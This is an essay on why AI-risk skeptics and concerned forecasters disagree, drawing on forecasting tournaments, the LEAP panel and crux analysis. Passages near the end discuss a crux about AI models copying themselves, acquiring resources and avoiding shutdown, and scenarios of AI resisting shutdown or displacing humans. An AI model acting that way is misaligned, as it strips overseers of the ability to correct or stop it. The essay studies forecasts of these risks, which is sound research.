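The podcast study can't show where these views come from, because Koçak and colleagues describe the reasons people give and make no claim about why they give them. A guest with a lifelong dread of machines could still offer a purely causal argument, so the shortage of conflicts over values doesn't rule out temperament as an influence. The researchers also matched the two sides' arguments by hand to find the main themes, so "design versus emergence" is partly their own interpretation. Pessimistic conclusions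 rested on more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). This fits the idea that worried people put more trust in long chains of reasoning, but the difference is small, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may simply have felt they had to argue harder.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named one side of this divide in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity. They don't deny that AI will have large effects, but they reject both utopian and dystopian visions because those visions treat it as something like "a separate species". The concerned group in the collaboration treated AI this way when they reasoned from what humans had done to other animals.

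People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have replied by rejecting the comparison. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, after which arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), grants that benchmarks can overstate how useful AI is in practice, that reliability lags behind capability, and that new technology spreads slowly where safety is critical. But it still argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. As with LeCun and Yampolskiy, people can agree about much of the record and disagree about whether AI will follow it.

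### Temperament, or history in condensed form

In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". An assumption that seems true by definition to the person who holds it might only express that person's temperament. The collaboration offers some support for this. Both camps admitted that their reasoning could fail. The concerned group knew that many predicted revolutions had never arrived, and the skeptics knew that large changes sometimes happen quickly. Each camp still kept returning to its usual method. Rosenberg and colleagues could not say why, but suggested some mixture of professional training, personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI.

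Two candidate traits are conscientiousness, which the researchers suspected in the punctual skeptics, and openness to experience, which some reviewers suspected in the concerned group. The participants took no personality test, so both ideas are conjectures. The skeptics' punctuality also has a simpler possible explanation, since all of them had already completed one long forecasting tournament, and people who miss deadlines are less likely to finish one. The Forecasting Research Institute lists both traits as subjects for future research. It also wants to know whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI trust them in other debates, and whether these people forecast more or less accurately. If they trusted such arguments on every subject, a general disposition would be more plausible.

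The objection is that an assumption can summarize evidence. One skeptic said that discussing thought experiments at college had taught them to be very suspicious of such arguments. A critic could call that suspicion a disposition because the skeptic had it long before considering AI risk, but they could equally have learned it by watching clever arguments fail. Someone who has seen hundreds of predictions come true late or not at all may be right to expect the next one to be late, even if they can't list the earlier ones.

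On this view, both camps have evidence but disagree about which past cases are similar enough to the present one to serve as a guide, known as the reference class. Participants mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the growth that followed other new technologies, the panic over the Y2K computer bug, and the extinctions that followed the arrival of modern humans. Wesley (an alias), a concerned participant, thought that having so many possible reference classes should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

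Some arithmetic supports Wesley. Suppose one reference class implies a 0.03% chance of catastrophe this century and another implies 30%. Someone who thinks the second class has a 10% chance of being the right one should forecast about 3%. To forecast 0.12%, the skeptics' final median, they would have to be 99.7% sure that the second class doesn't apply. To forecast the concerned group's 20%, they would have to be only about two-thirds sure that it does. Very low forecasts therefore require much more confidence about the choice of reference class than high ones do.

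A skeptic can reply that 30% is the wrong figure for the second class. Humans wiped out many large mammals, but they still share the planet with many species they could easily harm. The skeptic called Blake asked who in their right mind would hunt down every cockroach, even those living nowhere near people. The concerned group answered that humans mostly don't hate the species they destroy, and that an AI could likewise kill people by using up the resources they depend on. Both sides were arguing from the same history, but they disagreed about whether humans facing an advanced AI would be more like mammoths or cockroaches.

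### A hard case: a century without extinction

Humanity has survived every century so far. This record is a good test of both views because it is long and undisputed, yet the two camps draw opposite conclusions from it about the safety of a new kind of machine.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event from a short or one-sided record. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) for the next trial. It assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before the first trial.

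| Record used | Cases (n) | Bad outcomes (s) | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century of human existence, taken as 300,000 years | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| The last century only | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Centuries shared with machines smarter than people | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Arrivals of a much more intelligent species | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Depending on the record used, the same formula gives answers from 0.03% to 67%, and it provides no basis for choosing between them. None of these answers is a serious forecast of AI risk. The 50% is just the formula's starting assumption, since there are no cases to learn from. The last row treats the spread of modern humans as a single case because the same species caused all the extinctions that followed.

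Humanity's long record of survival helps little in judging the risk from AI. Suppose one person believes that machines much smarter than people would kill everyone, and another believes that they would be harmless. Both would have expected humanity to survive every century in which no such machine existed. The record is equally probable under either belief, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person should change their view because of it. It is good evidence about the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and ordinary diseases, which existed throughout.

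The last century might still provide indirect evidence, because people have lived with nuclear weapons for most of it. Suppose a reckless civilization had a 60% chance of surviving that period and a careful one had a 90% chance. Suppose also that a reckless civilization would certainly let AI destroy it and a careful one never would. Survival so far would then have a likelihood ratio of two-thirds and lower a 20% forecast to about 14%, which is modest reassurance even under these generous assumptions. The evidence may be weaker still because nobody would be left to observe a century that ended in extinction, though how to allow for that is disputed.

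Wesley and Blake argued about this case on a video call. Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. The driver hasn't crashed yet, but that is no reason to expect them to stay on the road. Blake replied that anyone making a forecast for 2100 has to estimate when the car will crash as well as whether it will. They suspected that people had settled on this century because it is about as long as a human life.

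Wesley then asked about aliens far more intelligent than humans who arrived on Earth and preferred an atmosphere people can't breathe. Wesley argued that if Blake would be terrified of them, the long human record was not the real reason for Blake's low forecast, and they should be discussing whether AI would resemble the aliens. Blake agreed, but wouldn't choose between expecting such an AI to turn out fine and expecting it not to arrive this century ("I don't discount either scenario"). Blake mainly thought the world was too complicated for any story about extinction to be likely. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Unforeseen events can be bad as well as good, so uncertainty alone doesn't favor survival.

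Neither view of the assumptions is entirely right here. The skeptics' record and the concerned group's record both contain real evidence, so the assumptions are more than temperament. But neither record is enough to determine which one a new machine belongs to. People have to judge that on some other basis, which could be knowledge of how AI systems work, such as whether they pursue goals of their own, or a general feeling about how the world goes.

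### When an assumption works as evidence

A starting assumption works as evidence to the extent that its holder can say what would change it, and does change it when that happens. If it summarizes a set of cases, learning that the cases were different should change it. Actually changing it matters because it is easy to name a condition that one never expects to be met.

Some participants did well on this test. A concerned participant called Pascal asked a skeptic called Flint whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint said it would. Pascal said they would change their own forecast if they became convinced that extermination would be difficult for any AI. The concerned participant who had relied on the fate of other human species actually lowered their forecast when that precedent turned out to be less bleak than they had thought.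 The change matched evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Someone with a fixed dread of AI would probably have found another precedent instead of lowering their forecast.

A well-supported assumption should be hard to shift, so we can't judge whether an assumption counts as evidence by how much people change their views. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they find it strange that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had apparently drawn readers toward their view. This is reasonable, since one model should make little difference to a thesis about technology in general. But if no single release counts for or against the thesis, its holders need to say what would. The AI Futures Project has made its own view easier to test by predicting that a self-improvement loop will begin in two to ten years. If none has begun within ten years, the project will have been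 wrong, though that is a long time to wait for a result.

People also sometimes misjudge what would change their minds. Members of the concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but some of them lowered their forecasts considerably when governments began to pay attention that spring.

The skeptics' answers about economic growth are harder to interpret. Growth of more than 15% in a single year would directly contradict the assumption that the world changes slowly, yet four of the 11 skeptics said it would not change their forecasts of catastrophe. They might have been holding on to a conclusion regardless of the evidence. But Flint, one of the four, thought extinction would come from badly misaligned AI, if it came at all, and couldn't see what growth had to do with it. If that was the real reason, Flint's low forecast never depended much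 on the assumption of slow change.

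## How forecasters respond to events, and who has been right so far

Months of argument barely changed anyone's forecast of catastrophe in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Events might change forecasts more, because an opponent's reasoning is easier to dismiss than a machine doing something you thought it couldn't. Researchers can now use LEAP and the XPT to check whether events moved forecasters and whose expectations were more accurate.

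### Nine months of news

LEAP asked the same panelists in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answered using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives each person an expected level. The table shows the average expected levels from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

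| Expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

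These averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of this must be noise, because people rarely give the same answer to a vague question twice. But some panelists may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same nine months of news.

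Panelists could also have influenced one another. The institute published its first results in November 2025, so the superforecasters could have raised their forecasts because they saw that the experts' were higher. But imitation can't explain all of the change, since it would have lowered the experts' forecasts, which also rose. The simplest explanation is that progress in AI impressed both groups, and impressed the superforecasters more because they had expected less.

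Respondents to the spring survey also made forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but there are no earlier answers for comparison. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because these dates are conditional, a person who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

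Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate earlier than the experts did (2028 versus 2030). In the XPT, they had predicted slower AI progress than the experts. The two studies recruited different experts, so this isn't a simple reversal, but it suggests that superforecasters are not committed to predicting slow AI progress.

### Expecting more from AI without fearing it more

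Silver's scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good. The Forecasting Research Institute would have to repeat a question about risk to find out whether the same events changed people's views of the danger. LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes, but the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives no earlier answers for comparison.

The wave does show how much a change of view about progress should affect forecasts of catastrophe. Panelists forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures, considers only these two possibilities, and doubles their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their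 forecast of catastrophe should rise only modestly, from 3.6% to 5.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

Even someone who went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would multiply their odds of catastrophe by only 5.4. In the XPT, the experts' median odds on a similar question were 6.3 times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about progress up to 2030 could not have produced a gap that large if both groups had accepted the same odds of catastrophe under slow progress and the same odds under rapid progress. They must also disagree about what powerful AI would do to people, or about progress after 2030.

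The superforecasters were not simply more relaxed about AI. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. They were also the most optimistic group in the spring survey, where about 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 58% of experts and 42% of the public. If a general good or bad feeling about AI determined forecasts of harm, the most optimistic group should have expected the fewest disasters. (These are differences between groups, and the pattern among individuals could be different.)

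According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists in the tenth wave also thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. As in the 2023 study, expecting fast change went with higher forecasts of both benefit and harm.

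### The first answers from the XPT

LEAP shows how people changed their minds, but its forecasts are too recent to show much about who was right. The XPT's forecasts date from 2022, and 38 of its short-run questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows some of the largest surprises the Forecasting Research Institute found. In the first four rows, the percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

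| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred |
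| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On average, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Dividing the experts' probability for an outcome by the superforecasters' measures how strongly that outcome favors the experts' view of AI progress. For the olympiad result, the ratio was 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts' view if the outcomes were independent. But much the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so someone who underestimated that improvement would get them all wrong for a single reason. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker than a ratio of 65 suggests,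 and perhaps not much stronger than that from a single outcome.

The experts were further off on both climate questions. They expected hydrogen to cost less than half of what it did, and they expected 60 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured as actually was. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

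Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result gives some support to the skeptics in the 2023 study, who assumed that the world usually changes slowly, at least on ordinary questions about the next few years. But the no-change rule would have missed all the AI results in the table. It would also never predict an unprecedented catastrophe, so its good score is no reason to think that none is coming.

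### Fast change, or faith in one's own field

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. A general expectation of fast change would explain this, and it would also make people's forecasts more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

However, the experts in the two fields were different people, and nobody has shown that the AI specialists who expected high benchmark scores also expected cheap hydrogen. Perhaps specialists tend to overrate their own field's prospects, since people who doubt a technology are less likely to spend a career on it, and those who work on it hear more about its promising results. If so, the AI specialists may have been as enthusiastic about their field as the climate specialists were about theirs, but their technology happened to meet their expectations. That enthusiasm would be a kind of disposition,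 but a narrow one that differs by field.

The superforecasters provide a better test because they made forecasts about both AI and climate technology. They underestimated progress in AI but greatly overestimated it in climate technology, where they expected companies to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide as they actually did. A general belief in slow change could explain why they expected less progress than the specialists on both subjects, but not why they overestimated climate technology.

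The institute could test both explanations by comparing each person's forecasts for AI and climate technology. If the superforecasters who expected most from AI also expected most from hydrogen and carbon capture, a general expectation of fast change would be a plausible explanation. If their answers on the two subjects were unrelated, the difference between the groups would look more like specialists' enthusiasm for their own fields. Either way, four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to establish who tends to be right.

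### Short-run accuracy and the risk in 2100

If one camp had been much more accurate so far, its forecasts for 2100 would deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

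A reader therefore can't use the participants' overall record to choose between high and low forecasts of AI risk. One camp may still be more likely to be right about 2100. Two people who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 20% can be equally good at predicting the price of hydrogen, even though one of them is badly wrong about extinction.

The study could also have missed a weak relationship between skill and worry, though its result makes a strong one unlikely. Even if all 169 participants answered every question, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also partly luck, which weakens any measured correlation. If luck accounted for half of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which the study probably couldn't distinguish from zero.

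Combining accuracy across all subjects may also have hidden a link between predicting AI progress well and expecting more risk from AI. The AI specialists were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that then occurred. If the same is true of individuals, their results on unrelated questions about energy and weapons could cancel out the pattern in the overall score. Comparing forecasts of AI risk with accuracy on AI questions alone would be more informative, though four closely related outcomes would not support a firm conclusion.

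A more basic problem is that starting assumptions matter far more to a forecast for 2100 than to one for next year. If these assumptions hardly affect short-run scores, even hundreds of short-run questions wouldn't reveal which ones are right.

One kind of accuracy did go with lower forecasts of risk, namely skill at predicting other participants' answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100 for the best and worst fifths of each group:

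| Skill at predicting others' answers | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Worst fifth | 7% | 32% |

The essay suggests that people who can predict others' answers plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their low forecasts. But the same pattern would appear if people assumed that others think as they do. Suppose two experts both assume that their colleagues agree with them, one with a forecast of 0.1% and the other with a forecast of 40%. The experts' median was 6%, so the first would misjudge it by about 6 percentage points and the second by 34. The worried expert looks much worse despite having the same bias. Measured in odds, the unworried expert would be further off. The table may therefore partly reflect the scale on which the organizers measured errors. Still, Karger and colleagues found that strong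 proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, so some of the misjudgment was real.

The next XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favor of the experts. If not, it will be 99/91, or about 1.09, in favor of the superforecasters. It would take 26 independent negative results of this kind to balance a single positive one. People who think dramatic events are very unlikely can be right year after year and build almost no advantage over people who think them merely unlikely, and a single such event can erase that advantage. This makes it hard for a correct skeptic to win the argument about catastrophe by pointing to a good record.

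### The record up to late 2026

The XPT scores stop in mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months to come true.

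| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
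| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd is not a neutral judge. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and chose which forecasts to discuss in an article arguing that people had underestimated AI. But the list of Todd's own failures is long, and several of the errors in the table are too large to be explained by the choice of examples. Todd also credits the slow-change forecasts that did well. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Over these 18 months, someone who expected AI to improve quickly but institutions to change slowly would have made more accurate forecasts than someone who expected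 both to change at the same speed.

AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd blames many of the errors on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether this would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. Another mistake was to think about test scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects a score of 10% to rise to only 12% in the next step will be far too low.

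These mistakes can be explained without a general dislike of fast change, though they also persisted. LEAP panelists raised their expectations in spring 2026, but even then their median forecasts for the longest software task AI would manage by the end of the year were 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Forecasters who update correctly should be surprised in both directions about equally often. If they keep being surprised in the same direction, they are probably updating too little, as they would if they strongly assumed slow change. But one mistaken belief about the trend could also have affected many questions at once, so a run of errors over 18 months is suggestive but not conclusive.

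The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. The LEAP experts came closer. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

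In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, although formal validation could take several years. In November AI proved another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of people compiled it, several independent programs checked it, and the communities certified it within a day or so. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude model with the solution, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* also attributes it to AI.

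A forecast of 60% by 2040 correctly rated success as more likely than not, but it allowed 15 years for something that took about one. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. The same calculation gives 10.5% a year for an expert who forecast 81% and 2.3% for one who forecast 30%. The first expert therefore gave success within about a year roughly 4.5 times the probability that the second did. This is evidence in favor of the people who expected fast progress, but it justifies at most a moderately large update.

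Few people predicted such a result, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but so would anyone have been who always expects great things from technology. Without Schmidt's forecasts about technologies that disappointed, we can't tell whether this one came from insight into AI or from general enthusiasm for technology.

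### One record, two readings

Events led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect faster AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was an important reason. In Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won olympiad gold in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026, though that September result still needs formal validation.

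Patel's argument depends on a similarity between mathematics and AI research. A computer can check a proof, and a laboratory can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, so in both fields AI can make many attempts and keep what works. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does because laboratories want better models, not theory for its own sake. Patel also cites METR, an evaluation organization, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

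A fixed temperament is a poor explanation for this change of mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes having argued for the previous year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Events may not be the only cause of the change, since Patel also spent the three months before the essay debating the question with other people. Patel was perhaps easier to persuade than the XPT's participants because the arguments came at the same time as results that seemed to confirm them.

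Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knows the same results but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation that Patel hosted later that month, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10% to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference. In odds, 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, which is half the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction in the XPT.

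Erdil thinks AI progress is real and expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The disagreement is about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of computing power and data, with each improvement helping it find the next, until it makes many years' worth of progress in a few months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to make it likely.

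People can accept the same record and still disagree about what comes next. Suppose two people both give a 70% chance that AI will soon automate AI research, but one gives an 80% chance that a powerful loop will follow and the other gives 25%. Their forecasts of an intelligence explosion are then 56% and 17.5%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might raise the 70% for both of them, but it is much weaker evidence about the second step, where they disagree. Nobody has yet seen that step happen, so people have to estimate its probability from theory, analogies with other kinds of research, or a general sense of how fast things can change.

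We can't tell from Erdil's forecast alone which of these matters most. Someone who now gives 20% may have started at 5% and made a large update, or started at 20% and made none. To know which, we would need Erdil's forecasts from both before and after the breakthroughs. Even if Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed about dates, they might still disagree about risk, because they also disagreed about how well much more capable AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

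## Methods for separating disposition from evidence

Current forecasts alone can't show how much of a disagreement like Erdil and Kokotajlo's comes from evidence. Researchers can also ask people in advance what would change their minds, split the variation in answers into components, randomly assign which evidence people see, or compare human forecasts with those of AI models. Nobody has yet used these methods to weigh attitudes toward technology against evidence about AI, but some of them have produced relevant results.

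### Asking people what would change their minds

Much of the 2023 adversarial collaboration was a search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's belief about a larger question, in this case whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For each candidate crux, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's forecast should be if it didn't happen, since the two forecasts, weighted by the chances of the event happening or not, must average to the person's current forecast.

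They ranked the cruxes by value of information, the amount a person expects to learn about the larger question from the answer to the smaller one:

value of information = P(crux) × D(if it happens) + P(no crux) × D(if it doesn't)

D = q × log(q/p) + (1−q) × log((1−q)/(1−p))

Here p is the current forecast of catastrophe and q is the forecast after learning the answer. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much higher q would score than p on average if q is right. Rosenberg and colleagues used base-10 logarithms. Base 2 gives D in bits and leaves the ratios between values of D the same.

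One of their examples is a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening.

| | Chance | New forecast | D (bits) | Chance × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.1780 | 0.0356 |
| It doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0082 | 0.0065 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0421 |

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would give this person an average of 0.811 bits of information, and resolving the crux would give about 5% of that. The share is low, even though the event would cut the person's forecast by three quarters, because the event probably won't happen and its absence would change the forecast little.

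The comparison with an oracle matters because skeptics' own forecasts imply that they have less to learn. Someone at 0.1% would expect to gain only 0.011 bits of information even from an oracle. They also can't consistently expect to change their mind by much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that their future forecast would be above 1%, their current forecast would have to be above 0.1%.

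For the median concerned participant, the most informative question on the list had 5.29% of the informational value of an oracle, compared with 9.53% for the median skeptic. Some popular topics had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% up to 2030 and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

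In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their forecasts. Eight superforecasters then rated the resulting questions. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a failed response to them, was on average 6.34% as informative as an oracle. The best of the popular questions from existing forecasting platforms reached 0.28%. The interviews produced better questions, but even those left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

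### Cruxes that would bring two people together

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is the amount by which a pair's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement afterwards

The measure of disagreement adds up what each person in a pair would gain in score by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. This sum equals the difference between their two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds. The two possible answers to the crux were weighted using the geometric mean of the pair's odds on it.

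The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. In the median pair on this question, the skeptic Blake gave it a 15% chance and the concerned participant Yael gave it 31.5%. Their combined estimate was 22.2%.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
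|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.81 |

The researchers' measure of expected disagreement falls by 5.35%, which they express as a drop of about 1.2 points in the 22.7-point gap. They got 1.2 by applying the percentage to the gap in points, but weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 1.0. On the log-odds scale, the expected gap falls by less than 2%.

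Even this small convergence depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about the crux. Yael's own probabilities imply an expected future forecast of 22.9%, the same as today's, so Yael has no reason to expect the gap in percentage points to narrow. Blake thinks METR is less likely to find these abilities and so expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21%. Neither expects Blake's forecast to move much. If METR never finds the abilities, Yael will have overestimated the likelihood of a danger sign and will be somewhat less worried, while Blake will think much the same as before.

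The answers to other questions would increase disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, would lower their risk estimate from 30% to 15% if three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, and raise it to about 34% otherwise. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the gap between Riley and Claire should grow.

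Among the questions resolving by 2030, both groups expected to learn most from whether people on their own side changed their minds. For the median concerned participant, the question about alignment researchers was worth 2.43% as much as an oracle, and a question about whether superforecasters would become worried was worth 0.43%. For the median skeptic, they were worth zero and 1.15%. These are odd cruxes to use for separating disposition from evidence, because a person's disposition may affect whose changes of mind they count as evidence.

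The best crux leaves 95% of the disagreement unexplained, but this doesn't show that disposition accounts for the rest. The question about catastrophe runs to 2100, and much of the evidence that could settle it will not exist by 2030. Several cruxes together might also explain more of the disagreement than any one of them, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once.

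Disposition can also affect the conditional forecasts. If forecasters are asked to suppose that an AI has resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies governments, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory incident that barely meets the definition. They would then give different forecasts for what looks like the same evidence.

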